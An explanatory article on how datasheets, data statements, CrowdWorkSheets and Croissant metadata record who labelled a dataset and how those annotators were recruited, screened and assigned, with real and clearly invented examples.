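# Datasheets and Data Statements: Recording Who Labelled a Dataset and How They Were Recruited, Selected and Assigned

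## What are datasheets and data statements, and why record who did the labelling?

A datasheet is a document in which the builders of a dataset answer a set list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, and what other people should and should not use it for. A data statement is a similar document for language datasets, describing the texts, the people who produced them and the people who labelled them. Both proposals date from 2018 and respond to a common practice in machine learning, where researchers and companies train and test systems on data that somebody else collected, often knowing little about how it was collected.

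Much of what they don't know concerns the labels. A label is a judgement attached to an item, such as "abusive" for a comment or "favourable" for a review. The people who make these judgements are called annotators, and developers usually treat their judgements as the right answers when training or testing a system. Yet *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that research papers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) often leave it unclear who the annotators were.

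### How a comment gets its label

Wikipedia's editors talk to one another on discussion pages, and some of their comments are abusive. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) set out to measure how many. They had 63 million English comments from 2004 to 2015, far more than anyone could pay people to read, so they had people label a small part and trained a classifier on those labels to score the rest. Only about 0.9 per cent of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks. To give the classifier enough examples, they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9 per cent of those comments were attacks.

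Then they needed annotators. Recruitment consists of the channel used to reach possible annotators and the offer made to them. Here the channel was CrowdFlower, an online platform that distributes small tasks to a crowd of workers. This choice affected the labels before anyone had read a comment, because people who had no account on the platform, or didn't think the task worth the money, had no say in what counted as an attack.

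The next step is selection, which covers the filters, tests and removals that determine whose labels the creators keep. Each CrowdFlower worker took a test of ten comments, and anyone who scored below 70 per cent was excluded. More test comments were later mixed in with the real ones at a rate of one in ten. This removed roughly the worst 2 per cent of contributors. The researchers devised the test set, so to pass, a worker had to agree with them at least seven times in ten about what an attack is. A test made up of blatant insults would exclude only people who weren't paying attention, but one with borderline comments could exclude workers who disagreed with the researchers. There was little room for that here, since so few contributors were removed.

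The instructions matter too. The workers saw the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" and a few boxes to tick for options such as an attack on the recipient, an attack on somebody else or a quoted attack. Wulczyn and colleagues had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement between annotators.

Assignment is the rule that decides which annotator labels which item. At least ten different people labelled each comment, but no fixed group of ten labelled the whole collection. Suppose a platform hands the next comment to whoever is online. Europeans would then label most of a batch posted in the European morning, and people elsewhere would label most of a batch posted twelve hours later, without anyone having planned it.

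The ten people often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, was 0.45, which Wulczyn and colleagues describe as in line with other crowdsourced studies of abusive comments. To train a classifier, creators aggregate the judgements, which means combining several annotators' labels for an item into one. They usually do this by majority vote, so a comment that seven of ten people see as an attack is labelled an attack, just as if all ten had seen one. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried keeping the share, so that the same comment counts as 0.7 of an attack. The classifiers trained on shares did better, even at predicting the majority's verdict, which suggests that the outvoted labels carry information.

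### What the final labels leave out

The last step is release. Wulczyn and colleagues published their human labels, and a related release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, covers more than 100,000 comments rated as toxic or healthy, with some demographic data on each worker. Most dataset creators publish less. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) sort releases into four levels of detail, and the least detailed level is the most common. The table applies these levels to an invented comment that ten people rated for toxicity.

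| What the creators release | What a user sees | What the user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| One aggregated label | "Not toxic" | Whether the vote was ten to nil or six to four |
| The share of each label | Four of ten chose "toxic" | Whether the same people dissent on comment after comment |
| Annotator-level labels (each person's own label, under an anonymous identifier) | Annotators 3, 12, 40 and 71 chose "toxic" | What those four have in common, if anything |
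| Annotator-level labels with background information | The four annotators' ages, genders and so on | Who never joined, and whom the test removed |

The losses in the upper rows can be large. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority vote in datasets that have annotator-level labels. In a dataset of emotions, 27 of the 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority on which texts express disgust. In a dataset of positive and negative sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. Prabhakaran and colleagues allow that some of these people may have been careless or misunderstood the task. Others may have read the texts differently because of who they are, since people with different backgrounds sometimes label the same item differently. A user with only the aggregated labels can't tell these two groups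 apart, and won't know that these annotators disagreed with the majority.

The bottom row is the main reason to have a written document. More detailed label files can fix the problems in the first three rows, but no label file includes people who never heard of the task or who failed the test on the first day. Only the dataset's creators know about these exclusions, so they have to write them down. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore ask creators to release annotator-level labels, with background information where they can do so responsibly, and to use a datasheet or data statement to explain how they recruited annotators, selected them and assigned data to them.

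### A seminar in Seattle and a habit from electronics

Data statements began at the University of Washington. In early 2017 the linguist Emily Bender was teaching a graduate seminar on ethics and NLP and invited Batya Friedman, an information scientist, to give a guest lecture. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, trace the project to a conversation over coffee after the lecture. The early work identified missing information about datasets as a key obstacle to reducing the harm that language systems do, according to *Data Statements*, the slides of a talk by Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2023).

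Friedman's lecture was about value sensitive design, an approach in which designers treat human values as part of the technical work from the start. Its practitioners alternate between conceptual questions (who has a stake in a system and what they need), technical questions and empirical ones. They count people affected by a system as stakeholders even if those people never use it. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) presented the data statement as both a value sensitive design solution and a professional practice. They had a precedent in psychology and medicine, where researchers have to report standard information about the people they studied.

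Bender and Friedman also took the value scenario, a short story about a technology in widespread use, from value sensitive design. In one of their scenarios, an American hospital shares a program that spots disease outbreaks from tweets. A hospital in Abuja adopts it and gets bad results, because the component that recognises English was trained only on edited American and British text and discards most Nigerian tweets as "not English". They argue that the staff in Abuja could have foreseen the problem if that component had come with a data statement. Another scenario describes how their own proposal could go wrong. A professional association makes data statements compulsory in 2028, after which fewer papers come from under-represented regions, and researchers stop making new datasets because an old one comes with a statement they can copy. Bender and Friedman concluded that the practice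 should spread widely before anyone standardises it.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset, including those of pictures, sensor readings and text, come with a datasheet. The idea came from the electronics industry, where every component, however simple, has a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues circulated a first draft in March 2018 and spent about two years revising the questions, partly by watching product teams at two American technology companies try to answer them. They changed the questions that teams could answer with just a yes or no. The final version dates from December 2021. Data statements were also revised after a 2020 workshop at which 38 practitioners drafted statements for their own datasets, and McMillan-Major and Bender published the third version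 of the schema in 2024.

### Two purposes, and a limit

Gebru and colleagues intend datasheets to serve two groups. Datasheets should help dataset creators reflect carefully on what they are doing, including its assumptions and risks, and give dataset users enough information to choose a suitable dataset for training, testing or studying a system.

Data statements share both purposes, but the emphasis has shifted towards planning. In 2018, Bender and Friedman wrote mainly about what developers and users could learn from a statement, and added that statements might come to inform how people put datasets together. Participants at the 2020 workshop suggested using them as a planning tool, a use that McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) say in *Data Statements* they hadn't anticipated. The 2024 guide lists planning first among its aims. A creator who reads the annotator questions early,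 rather than after release, can still hire people who resemble the writers of the texts, or adjust the instructions if that proves impossible.

Reflection can improve a dataset even if nobody reads the finished document, but informed choice requires a reader who is willing to act on it. The designers of both forms want people to write them by hand, because automating the answers would remove the reflection.

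Gebru and colleagues warn that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias or harm, partly because dataset creators can't foresee every use of a dataset. Bender and Friedman also write that data statements don't solve the whole problem of bias by themselves. Users also have to trust much of what creators write about annotators. An engineer who doubts a resistor's datasheet can measure the resistor, but a dataset user who can count the comments in a file can't check years later who labelled them.

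### Annotators and data subjects

McMillan-Major and Bender's 2024 guide defines data subjects as the people a dataset represents, either as users of language or as people the text refers to. For a toxic comment, they include the person who wrote it and anyone it insults by name. The annotators who judged the comment are a separate group, and they usually know neither the writer nor the person insulted.

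Data statements have one element for the people who produced the language and another for the annotators. McMillan-Major and colleagues argue that this separation helps users find the source of a problem. If a toxicity classifier keeps flagging harmless slang, the cause may be whose comments it learned from or who labelled them, and the remedies differ. Datasheets separate the two groups less clearly. Their questions about notice and consent concern the people whose data went into the dataset, while annotators are covered mostly by a question about who helped to collect the data and how they were paid. The worked example in *Datasheets for Datasets* is a collection of film reviews with no separate annotators, because the labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings.

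Knowing who produced the language in a dataset does not reveal who annotated it, or the reverse. One of Bender and Friedman's two sample data statements covers 49 interviews with staff of the international tribunal for Rwanda. It lists the interviewees' nationalities and kinds of work, but has no information about the transcribers at the outside company that made the first transcripts, who count as annotators. The other sample covers about 19,000 English tweets labelled for hate speech. The only information recorded about the 1,065 crowdworkers who labelled them is country of residence. For the sixteen experts, the data statement gives age, gender, ethnicity, class and native language. Only one of the sixteen gave English as a native language, alongside Danish, which a user could not have learned from the labels.

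The sample also records that the experts were chosen for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which a list of ages and languages would not include. In the 2023 slides, Bender and colleagues write that besides annotators' demographics, "we probably also need information" about how annotators were selected and the conditions they worked in.

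## What do datasheets and data statements ask about annotators?

A datasheet contains about fifty questions, and only one of them is directly about the people who did the work. A data statement has an element about annotators, which takes up two pages of the current guide. A data statement is therefore more useful for learning annotators' ages or languages. The two forms differ much less on recruitment, selection and assignment, because neither asks for much information about them.

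### One question about labour

Gebru and colleagues divide their questions into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset, from the motive for making it to its maintenance. In the group on data collection, they ask who took part (for example, students, crowdworkers or contractors) and how the creators paid them. This question has the same wording in a January 2020 draft and the final version of December 2021.

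An answer like "crowdworkers, at $9 an hour" is complete, but a user still doesn't know how many workers there were, which platform they came from or where they live. Some creators may not mention annotators at all, because the question is about collecting data and the form has a separate group of questions about labelling later on. In the Wikipedia study, the researchers assembled the comments and CrowdFlower workers only labelled them, so a creator in the same position who read the question literally would name only the researchers. Gebru and colleagues probably mean the question to cover annotators too, since crowdworkers are one of their examples.

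None of the questions in the labelling group is about people. The first asks whether the creators preprocessed, cleaned or labelled the data and, if so, asks for a description. Most of its examples are tasks for software, such as splitting text into words or filling in missing values. Two follow-up questions ask whether the creators kept the raw data and whether other people can get the software. Gebru and colleagues say these questions are meant to help users judge whether the processing suits their task. Texts reduced to word counts, for example, can't be used for a task that depends on word order. Creators could use the description to explain how many people judged each item and what instructions they had, but the question doesn't ask for these details.

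Some other questions could bring out facts about annotators indirectly. One is about errors and sources of noise, and a creator might answer it by reporting how often annotators disagreed. Another is about how the creators validated their collection procedures, and they could describe a test like the one for CrowdFlower workers there. The most promising question, in the group on uses, is whether anything about how the creators collected or labelled the data might affect later uses, and what a user could do about it. A creator could warn here that all the annotators live in one country, but only if they had already noticed the problem.

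The question about subpopulations is whether the dataset identifies groups, for instance by age or gender, and how large each one is. It is in the group on composition, so it concerns the people in the data, such as the writers of comments or the people in photographs, though it is easy to misread as a question about annotators. A datasheet could report that 52 per cent of the people in a dataset are women without recording anything about who labelled it.

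Creators may skip several datasheet questions, including those about notice and consent, if their dataset does not relate to people. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading that phrase broadly, so that it covers any text people wrote, but their example is about where the data came from, not who labelled it. A creator with a dataset of leaf photographs would probably skip these questions, even if crowdworkers had identified the species. The question about labour comes before the option to skip, so it still applies to the leaf dataset.

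Datasheets have so little on annotators partly because they have to work for every kind of data. In the January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that the most important facts about a dataset may be specific to its field. They gave an example from Bender and Friedman, that for language data it may be worth recording the native language or socioeconomic status of the people who labelled it. The final version suggests that creators of language datasets work Bender and Friedman's questions into their datasheets. That would add the annotator element of a data statement, but creators don't have to do this.

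### The annotator element from 2018 to 2024

When Bender and Friedman wrote version 1, papers presenting new language datasets usually described the annotation process carefully but seldom described the annotators beyond calling them experts or crowdworkers. Bender and Friedman found one notable exception, a 2016 collection of tweets whose crowdworkers came from the same places as the people who wrote the tweets. In their own form, they ask for six characteristics of the annotators. They argue that annotators' "social address", roughly their position in society, influences their experience of language and therefore how they perceive what they annotate.

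Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) published version 2 in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, which expanded the form and added advice on how to fill it in. McMillan-Major and Bender revised the form again for version 3. The table shows each version's questions about annotators.

| | Version 1 (2018) | Version 2 (2021) | Version 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
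| Elements in the whole form | 9 | 15 | 17 |
| Age, gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Native language | First language or languages, and proficiency in the language of the data | As in version 2 |
| Number of annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training | In linguistics or another relevant discipline | Any relevant training | Any relevant training |
| Pay | No | A link to information on pay, and how the creators set the rates | As in version 2 |
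| A separate description for each annotator role | No | No | Yes |
| Labels that software produced | No | Which parts of the annotation were automatic | Also the demographics behind the software's training data |

The changes in version 2 came from the 2020 workshop and a comparison with datasheets. The workshop's participants, who came from 16 countries, drafted their statements in small groups, with one person putting the questions to someone who knew the dataset. McMillan-Major and colleagues then checked each datasheet question for a matching element in their own form. Where they found none, they either made room for the information or ruled it out of scope. All the changes to the annotator element came from the workshop. The comparison with datasheets led to a change in the Metadata element, where version 2 asks about pay, so that question may have come from datasheets.

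The new fields for the number of annotators and their language proficiency fix weaknesses in version 1. That version called for the number of speakers a dataset represents but not the number of annotators, so a creator could give annotators' ages and genders without revealing how many there were. Almost none of the experts in Bender and Friedman's hate speech sample were native speakers of English, and a proficiency field would have prompted an explanation of how well they understood tweets full of slang.

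Version 3 keeps the same eight fields as version 2:

- age
- gender
- race or ethnicity
- socioeconomic status
- first language or languages
- proficiency in the language or languages of the data
- number of annotators
- relevant training

The 2024 changes were to the advice around the fields. Creators are now advised to use demographic categories chosen by the community being described, and to consult that community early. McMillan-Major and Bender trace version 3 to McMillan-Major's doctoral research, which brought in language communities as direct stakeholders in creating and documenting datasets.

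Creators should describe every group of annotators, but the eight fields are only suggestions for what to include. The wording in both guides shows how strict each piece of advice is. Imperatives are mandatory, "should" marks strong advice, and "we recommend" introduces one good way among several. Several rules about how to write the description are imperatives, so they are stricter than the list of fields.

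### The rules for filling it in

All three versions cover the people who wrote the annotation guidelines as well as those who followed them. Guideline writers decide what annotators should count as an attack or an insult, so they influence every label. If Wulczyn and colleagues had written a data statement, it should have included their own ages, languages and training.

McMillan-Major and Bender tell creators to describe each role separately if annotators had different roles. Suppose four people translate posts from Yoruba into English and forty English speakers then label the translations. A combined description would list 44 annotators, four of whom speak Yoruba, and a user might conclude that Yoruba speakers helped choose the labels. Creators must also keep "found" annotations, such as star ratings that people gave for their own purposes, separate from labels that they commissioned. If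 software produced some of the labels, creators should, as far as possible, give demographic information about the data that trained it, though this may be impossible for those who use a commercial language model.

Creators must also date the annotations. The stated reason is that demographic categories change over time, so readers need to know when a term such as an ethnic label was in use. Dates also help because a word that annotators considered harmless in 2012 may be a common insult by 2024.

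Descriptions have to be specific, so the creator should give a range or a set of categories instead of "all ages", and say whether annotators reported the information themselves or someone estimated it. If no one asked the annotators, the guide recommends estimating from studies of a larger population, such as a survey of the gender of Wikipedia editors, rather than using software that guesses gender from names. For annotators, this is a weak substitute, because a survey of everyone on a crowdwork platform describes the people who could have taken a task, who may be quite different from those who chose it, passed the test and did most of the labelling.

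Creators of a data statement must record what they don't know, and missing information doesn't excuse them from writing one. The instructions for datasheets are looser. Gebru and colleagues tell creators to skip questions that don't apply and to answer as many of the rest as they can. In their datasheet for someone else's dataset of film reviews, they wrote "Unknown" where they couldn't find an answer, but they don't require others to do the same. If a datasheet has no answer about pay, the reader can't tell whether the creators didn't know, didn't want to tell or thought the question didn't apply.

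Even careful authors can leave information out of a data statement. In the hate speech sample, the figures for the experts' gender, ethnicity and native language each add up to sixteen, but those for social class (five, seven and two) add up to fourteen. Bender and Friedman don't explain why two experts are missing from the social class figures.

The last rule is to report demographics for the dataset as a whole rather than for each annotator. This protects privacy, and the guide recommends giving ranges instead of exact values if there are only a few annotators. But separate totals don't show how characteristics combine. If six of ten annotators are women and five are over fifty, the number of women over fifty could be anything from one to five. Users also can't tell which labels came from which group. Read literally, the rule also forbids publishing the annotator-level labels with background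 information that Prabhakaran and colleagues ask for. One compromise would be to publish only totals in the data statement and keep individual backgrounds in a separate file with restricted access.

### What the Metadata element adds

The annotator element describes who the annotators were. The Metadata element, which is mainly a list of links, covers the work they did. In version 3, the three links lead to the annotation guidelines, documentation of the annotation process, and measures of quality such as agreement between annotators. The process documentation should cover how the creators protected annotators' anonymity, how much they paid them and which steps were automatic. The next element, on disclosure and ethical review, covers how the creators decided on the rates of pay, as well as funding, consent and conflicts of interest. A reader may therefore find the reasoning behind the pay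 in the statement but have to follow a link for the amount.

McMillan-Major and Bender don't list the platform, the entrance test or the way the creators distributed items among the suggested contents for "Annotation process", though the term is broad and a document with that title could well describe them. These details don't belong anywhere else in the form either, since the element on preprocessing explicitly excludes annotation.

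Both forms ask for much more detail about how creators choose data than about how they choose annotators. In a data statement, creators who take texts from a larger collection have to give the topics, keywords or other filters they used and their reasons for each. A datasheet asks whether the data is a sample, what it is a sample of, how the creators drew it and whether it is representative. Annotators are also a sample of a larger group, but neither form asks creators to answer the same questions about them.

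### The two forms compared

The table uses the final version of datasheets and version 3 of data statements. "No question" means that no part of the form calls for the information, although a creator can still add it.

| | Datasheet | Data statement |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The kind of worker, such as student or crowdworker. No question about the channel | No question |
| Selection | No question. A creator may mention tests when describing how they validated their procedures | No question about tests or removals. The linked process documentation may cover them |
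| Assignment | No question | No question. The number of annotators doesn't show how they divided the work |
| Demographics | No question about annotators | Eight suggested fields, which also apply to the authors of the guidelines |
| Pay | How the creators paid people, and how much | A link to information on pay, and how the creators set the rates |

Neither form covers how annotators were selected or assigned. Datasheets cover what kind of workers were recruited and how much they were paid, but neither form covers the recruitment channel. A later form, CrowdWorkSheets, was designed to fill these gaps.

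A good author can still include facts that none of the six fields cover. In the hate speech sample, for example, Bender and Friedman say that the crowdworkers came through CrowdFlower and give the reason for choosing the experts. They wrote the sample after conversations with the dataset's creator over about three months in 2018. The later guides recommend something similar, an interview in which someone from outside the project treats each element as a question. An outsider who hears that "crowdworkers" did the labelling is likely to ask where they came from, which somebody filling in the form alone at the end of a project may not think to record.

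For data other than language, data statements may lose their advantage over datasheets on demographics. In a thought experiment, McMillan-Major and colleagues each took a different kind of data (video for detecting motion, sensor readings for self-driving vehicles, and signals from brain implants or similar devices) and considered which of version 2's fifteen elements would still apply. They agreed that four would not, including the one on annotators. This is surprising, because people also label video and driving data, and two people may well disagree about whether a blurred shape is a pedestrian. McMillan-Major and colleagues expect designers to replace the four elements with ones suited to each kind of data, which could include a new element on annotators. Until then, the creator of an image dataset has to borrow the language version or use the single question in a datasheet.

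### One dataset in both forms

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A team at a British university collects 2,000 comments from a Lagos newspaper's website, written in Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin, and pays crowdworkers to mark each one as abusive or not. The relevant answers in a datasheet might read:

> Crowdworkers labelled the comments for £14 an hour. Three of them judged each comment, and we kept the majority's answer. The dataset does not identify any subpopulations.

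This answers the questions about labour, labelling and subpopulations. The annotator element of a data statement for the same dataset might read:

> Thirty-eight crowdworkers labelled the comments in March 2026. By their own account, they were aged 19 to 61. Twenty-one were women and 17 were men. Thirty-three were white and five were Asian. English was the first language of 36 and Polish of two. All of them read British English fluently. We did not ask about their income or whether they understood Nigerian Pidgin. None had relevant training. Two linguists in their forties, both white and native speakers of English, wrote the guidelines.

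Suppose the newspaper wants to use the dataset to train a filter for its own comments. Nothing in the datasheet would put its editors off, but the data statement should worry them, because it records that no annotator is known to understand one of the two languages in the data. The field for proficiency and the rule about unknown information required the team to disclose this. Under version 1, the team could have written only "native language: English (36), Polish (2)".

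Some facts would be missing from both documents. The team offered the task only to people with British accounts. Sixty people took an entrance test of ten comments, and nineteen failed, including all four applicants who had grown up in Nigeria. Those four failed because they read several remarks as friendly teasing, while the British linguists had classed them as abuse. The team later removed three more workers for careless answers. The platform gave each comment to whoever was free, and five of the remaining 38 people supplied half of the 6,000 labels.

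The editors would probably conclude from the data statement that no Nigerians had applied. They might ask the team to advertise in Lagos and relabel the comments, but the new applicants would fail the same test.

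## What do later forms and checklists add?

The British team in the invented example never had to explain its entrance test, because neither a datasheet nor a data statement has a question about one. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a form for annotation by crowdworkers that covers the choice of annotators in much more detail. Other forms have fewer questions about annotators but reach more dataset creators, because repositories and conferences have built them into the pages and submission systems that creators already use.

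### The five stages of CrowdWorkSheets

Díaz and colleagues reject the idea that crowdworkers are interchangeable. They cite a study of Twitter images from young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Annotators with ties to the community labelled the images differently from graduate students in social work, even though the students had trained for the task. But expertise can also cause labelling errors. Medical experts are more likely than other people to report that a text links two medical facts when it doesn't, because they already know the link exists.

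The form has 25 questions in five stages, and each stage begins with advice on what to consider.

| Stage | Questions | What creators describe |
|---|---|---|
| Task formulation | 5 | The subjective parts of the task, their assumptions about annotators, how they worded and tested the instructions, the risks to annotators, and the instructions in full |
| Selecting annotators | 6 | Whom they wanted, whom they kept out and who ended up in the pool |
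| Platform and infrastructure | 5 | The platform, why they chose it, whether it could supply the annotators they needed, how annotators could contact them, and pay |
| Analysis and evaluation | 4 | How they defined and checked quality, how and why annotators disagreed, and how individual answers became final labels |
| Release and maintenance | 5 | Whether the labels may go out of date, any control over later uses, what annotators know about the release, and whether they can withdraw |

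The six questions on selecting annotators, slightly shortened, are:

1. Should certain perspectives be privileged? If so, how did you seek them out?
2. Would certain perspectives be harmful to include? If so, how did you screen them out?
3. Did you use sociodemographic characteristics to select annotators, and how?
4. What statistics do you have on the make-up of the pool?
5. Do you have reason to believe that annotators' characteristics affected their labels?
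6. Which communities might a model trained on this dataset affect, and are they in the pool?

A data statement covers only the fourth of these. To answer the question about harmful perspectives, creators have to explain their decisions about whom to exclude, and to answer the one about affected communities, they have to compare the pool with people outside it. They also have to name the platform, which fills the gap on recruitment channels. But none of the 25 questions covers assignment or the number of annotators, though data statements have included the number since 2021.

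### An invented toxicity dataset

To show how the form works, Díaz and colleagues completed it for a hypothetical dataset. In the example, a team of researchers has 20,000 English tweets and wants annotators to rate each one for toxicity on a four-point scale. The ratings are for academic studies of content moderation. The team tells annotators that it expects them to disagree and wants their own judgement. It pays $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets, which should take no more than 15 minutes, so the rate is at least $25 an hour.

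The team gives priority to people who have experienced online harassment, defined broadly to include forum moderators and anyone who has seen content attacking an identity they share. It also aims for a rough gender balance and for at least 10 per cent of annotators to be over 65. Because the annotators live in several regions, the team sets no targets for race or ethnicity and reports only "decent representation among marginalized groups".

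The team then explains how it tried to keep out annotators who take part in hateful online communities. It picked several tweets that all its members considered unambiguously toxic and rejected anyone who did not label them as toxic.

From this answer, a user learns that everyone in the pool agreed with the researchers about those tweets. The dataset is probably a poor choice for measuring how far the public disagrees about toxicity, since some of the people most likely to disagree never reached the main task. The screen also works in only one direction, because an annotator who rates every tweet as toxic will pass. The team expects people who have experienced harassment to be more likely to see tweets as toxic, so both choices probably raise the toxicity ratings.

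The answer leaves out the tweets, how many people failed and who they were, so a user can't tell whether the screen worked as intended. Some of those who failed may have belonged to hateful communities, but others may have been careless or may not have recognised an insult from another country. A member of a hateful community could also pass by guessing what the researchers wanted to hear.

The team's later checks are more lenient. Each batch includes five checks: an instruction to give a particular answer, two repeated tweets, and two tweets that the researchers had already rated, one as inoffensive and one as highly offensive. The team discards any batch with two or more wrong answers, which removes 12 per cent of the data. It therefore keeps a batch from a careful annotator who disagrees with the researchers about one tweet, although the same disagreement in the entrance screen would have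 excluded that annotator. The sheet doesn't show whether the discarded batches came disproportionately from any group.

In another answer, agreement across the whole pool was low, but many demographic groups agreed among themselves and differed from the majority. These results, like the dataset, are fictional, so they illustrate a good answer but are not evidence about real annotators.

A long form also lets readers check one answer against another. Under risks, the team says it told annotators about steps to prevent their responses from being linked to sociodemographic information. Under analysis, it says it released every response with the annotator's demographics, in broad categories. The team may have meant that nobody could link a response to a named person, but an annotator who took the promise literally would have grounds to complain.

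CrowdWorkSheets would have partly helped the Lagos newspaper. The British team would have had to describe its ten-comment test under quality, and admit under affected communities that the pool had no Nigerians. But it could still have left the four Nigerian applicants who failed out of its answers, because there is no question about who failed, and a team that thinks of its test as a check on attention won't mention it under harmful perspectives.

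### A completed sheet from a real study

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) includes a completed sheet with its study of video labelling. Eighteen people watched surveillance-style footage, marked where events began and ended, and classed each event as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled ten videos, five from scratch and five with suggestions from a model, and six people labelled each of the 30 videos.

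The sheet records that the annotators were unpaid volunteers affiliated with a university, aged 18 to 50 and balanced by gender. Gutiérrez and colleagues write that the pool is not designed to represent every community that video analysis may affect, and that judgements of what is abnormal can vary between communities. They also describe the lack of pay as a limitation, because some of the footage was distressing.

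However, they answered only four of the six questions on selection, skipping those about harmful perspectives and statistics on the pool, although they gave the ages and gender balance in another answer. They also left out the whole stage on release and maintenance. When asked whether they privileged certain perspectives, they replied that they had used a "controlled university-affiliated cohort", which doesn't make clear whether they did.

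The question about the platform didn't work well here either. A crowdwork platform both supplies the workers and shows them the items, so readers can learn something about recruitment from its name. Gutiérrez and colleagues correctly named Label Studio, a program for labelling data, but a reader still doesn't know how they invited the volunteers or how many people declined.

CrowdWorkSheets is voluntary, so dataset creators can skip any part of it. Díaz and colleagues suggested that conferences could encourage this kind of documentation through their submission and reviewing guidelines. Some conferences now do this, but with their own shorter questions.

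### Free text and machine-readable fields

The questions in Data Cards, another form from Google, vary from team to team. Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* has each team assemble its own template of questions, which the dataset's producers then answer. One team may want a page about annotators and another a single line.

A dataset card on Hugging Face is a text file that appears on the dataset's main page. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, each dataset "may" have one. Creators can put a short block of machine-readable metadata at the top. Hugging Face's example has entries for language, name, tags, licence and type of task, but none for annotators, who are covered in the free text below under the heading "Who are the annotators?" The ABC Center, a biodiversity research centre, adapted its *Dataset Card Template* from Hugging Face's. In the template's one sentence of guidance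 under this heading, creators are asked for "the people or systems who created the annotations". On an unfilled card on Hugging Face, the annotation section is labelled "optional" and the text under this heading is "More Information Needed".

Free text leaves room for explanation but is slow to compare. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) wrote 143 questions, some based on CrowdWorkSheets, to compare the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices. They answered the questions by hand with "no", "yes", "yes with evidence or justification" or "not applicable". Even a "yes" meant only that the documentation mentioned something, and judging whether the creators had done it well would have taken a further step.

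MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, maintains Croissant, a format for describing datasets in files that programs can read. Its *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) added a vocabulary for responsible AI (RAI), with separate fields for annotators' demographics, the annotation platform, the number of labels per item, the annotation process, the analysis of the labels and any software that did the labelling. All of these fields hold plain text, so a program can find the demographics field in thousands of files but can't reliably extract figures from it, such as the number of women among the annotators.

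One of the specification's examples is DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations with a chatbot that people rated for safety. The demographics field describes the 104 raters in detail, with counts for women (57) and men (47), three age groups and five ethnic groups. The creators had recruited 123 people and removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The vocabulary has no field for selection, so this information is in the field for analysis, and there are no demographics for the 19. The platform field reads "Crowdworker annotators with task specific UI" and doesn't name the platform.

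Another example describes ROOTS, a huge multilingual collection of text for training language models. Its entry on bias is copied word for word from the one for DICES-350, with remarks about safety ratings and the ethnic groups of raters. No automatic check for missing fields would catch this mistake.

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (January 2026) goes further, with an example that links every label to the identifier, gender and age of the person who assigned it. A program could calculate from such a file what share of the labels came from women, or how many labels each person supplied. In the British example, that second calculation would have shown immediately that five people did half of the work. But such a file would break McMillan-Major and Bender's rule to report demographics only for the dataset as a whole.

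More than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face have Croissant metadata, according to the Open Data Institute. Most of this metadata probably contains nothing about annotators, because hosting platforms automatically fill in only the core fields, such as the name, licence and file structure, and someone has to add the responsible-AI fields manually.

### What conferences require in 2026

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, now requires every dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets Track to come with a Croissant file containing a minimum of responsible-AI metadata (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). The NeurIPS hosting guidelines require fields on limitations, biases, sensitive information, uses, social impact, synthetic data, source datasets and the activities that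 produced the data, but not the field for annotator demographics.

Authors can still describe annotators under activities, where the guidelines call for an account of the people, software and platforms involved. The guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online tool for filling in the fields, is more specific. Authors should give the annotators' institutions, languages and locations, and, for crowdsourcing, the platform, pay and prescreening criteria. Under biases, they should say whether the annotators were a homogeneous group. These details cover much of recruitment and selection, but an author can fill in the field by writing only "crowdworkers".

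An automatic NeurIPS validator checks that the file is valid and has every required field. Reviewers also check for the information, and a submission can be rejected if it is missing. The guidelines include no instruction to verify the answers, and reviewers probably couldn't do so.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences are the main ones in NLP, uses a checklist. Authors complete it as part of the submission form of ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles reviewing. If they used human annotators, they have to say whether their paper reports:

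- the full instructions
- how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate
- how they obtained consent
- whether an ethics board approved the work
- the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics

Authors answer each question yes or no. For a "yes" they say which section of the paper has the information, and for a "no" they give a reason or the missing information. A justified "no" isn't grounds for rejection, but ACL Rolling Review will reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to provide sections or reasons. The checklist has no question about entrance tests, removed annotators or how annotators were assigned.

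The question about demographics is also confusing. It concerns "the annotator population", but the guidance below it recommends a data statement describing "the author population that is the source of the data". These are different people, as the sample data statement on hate speech showed. Someone who has described who wrote the tweets but not who labelled them could answer "yes" in good faith.

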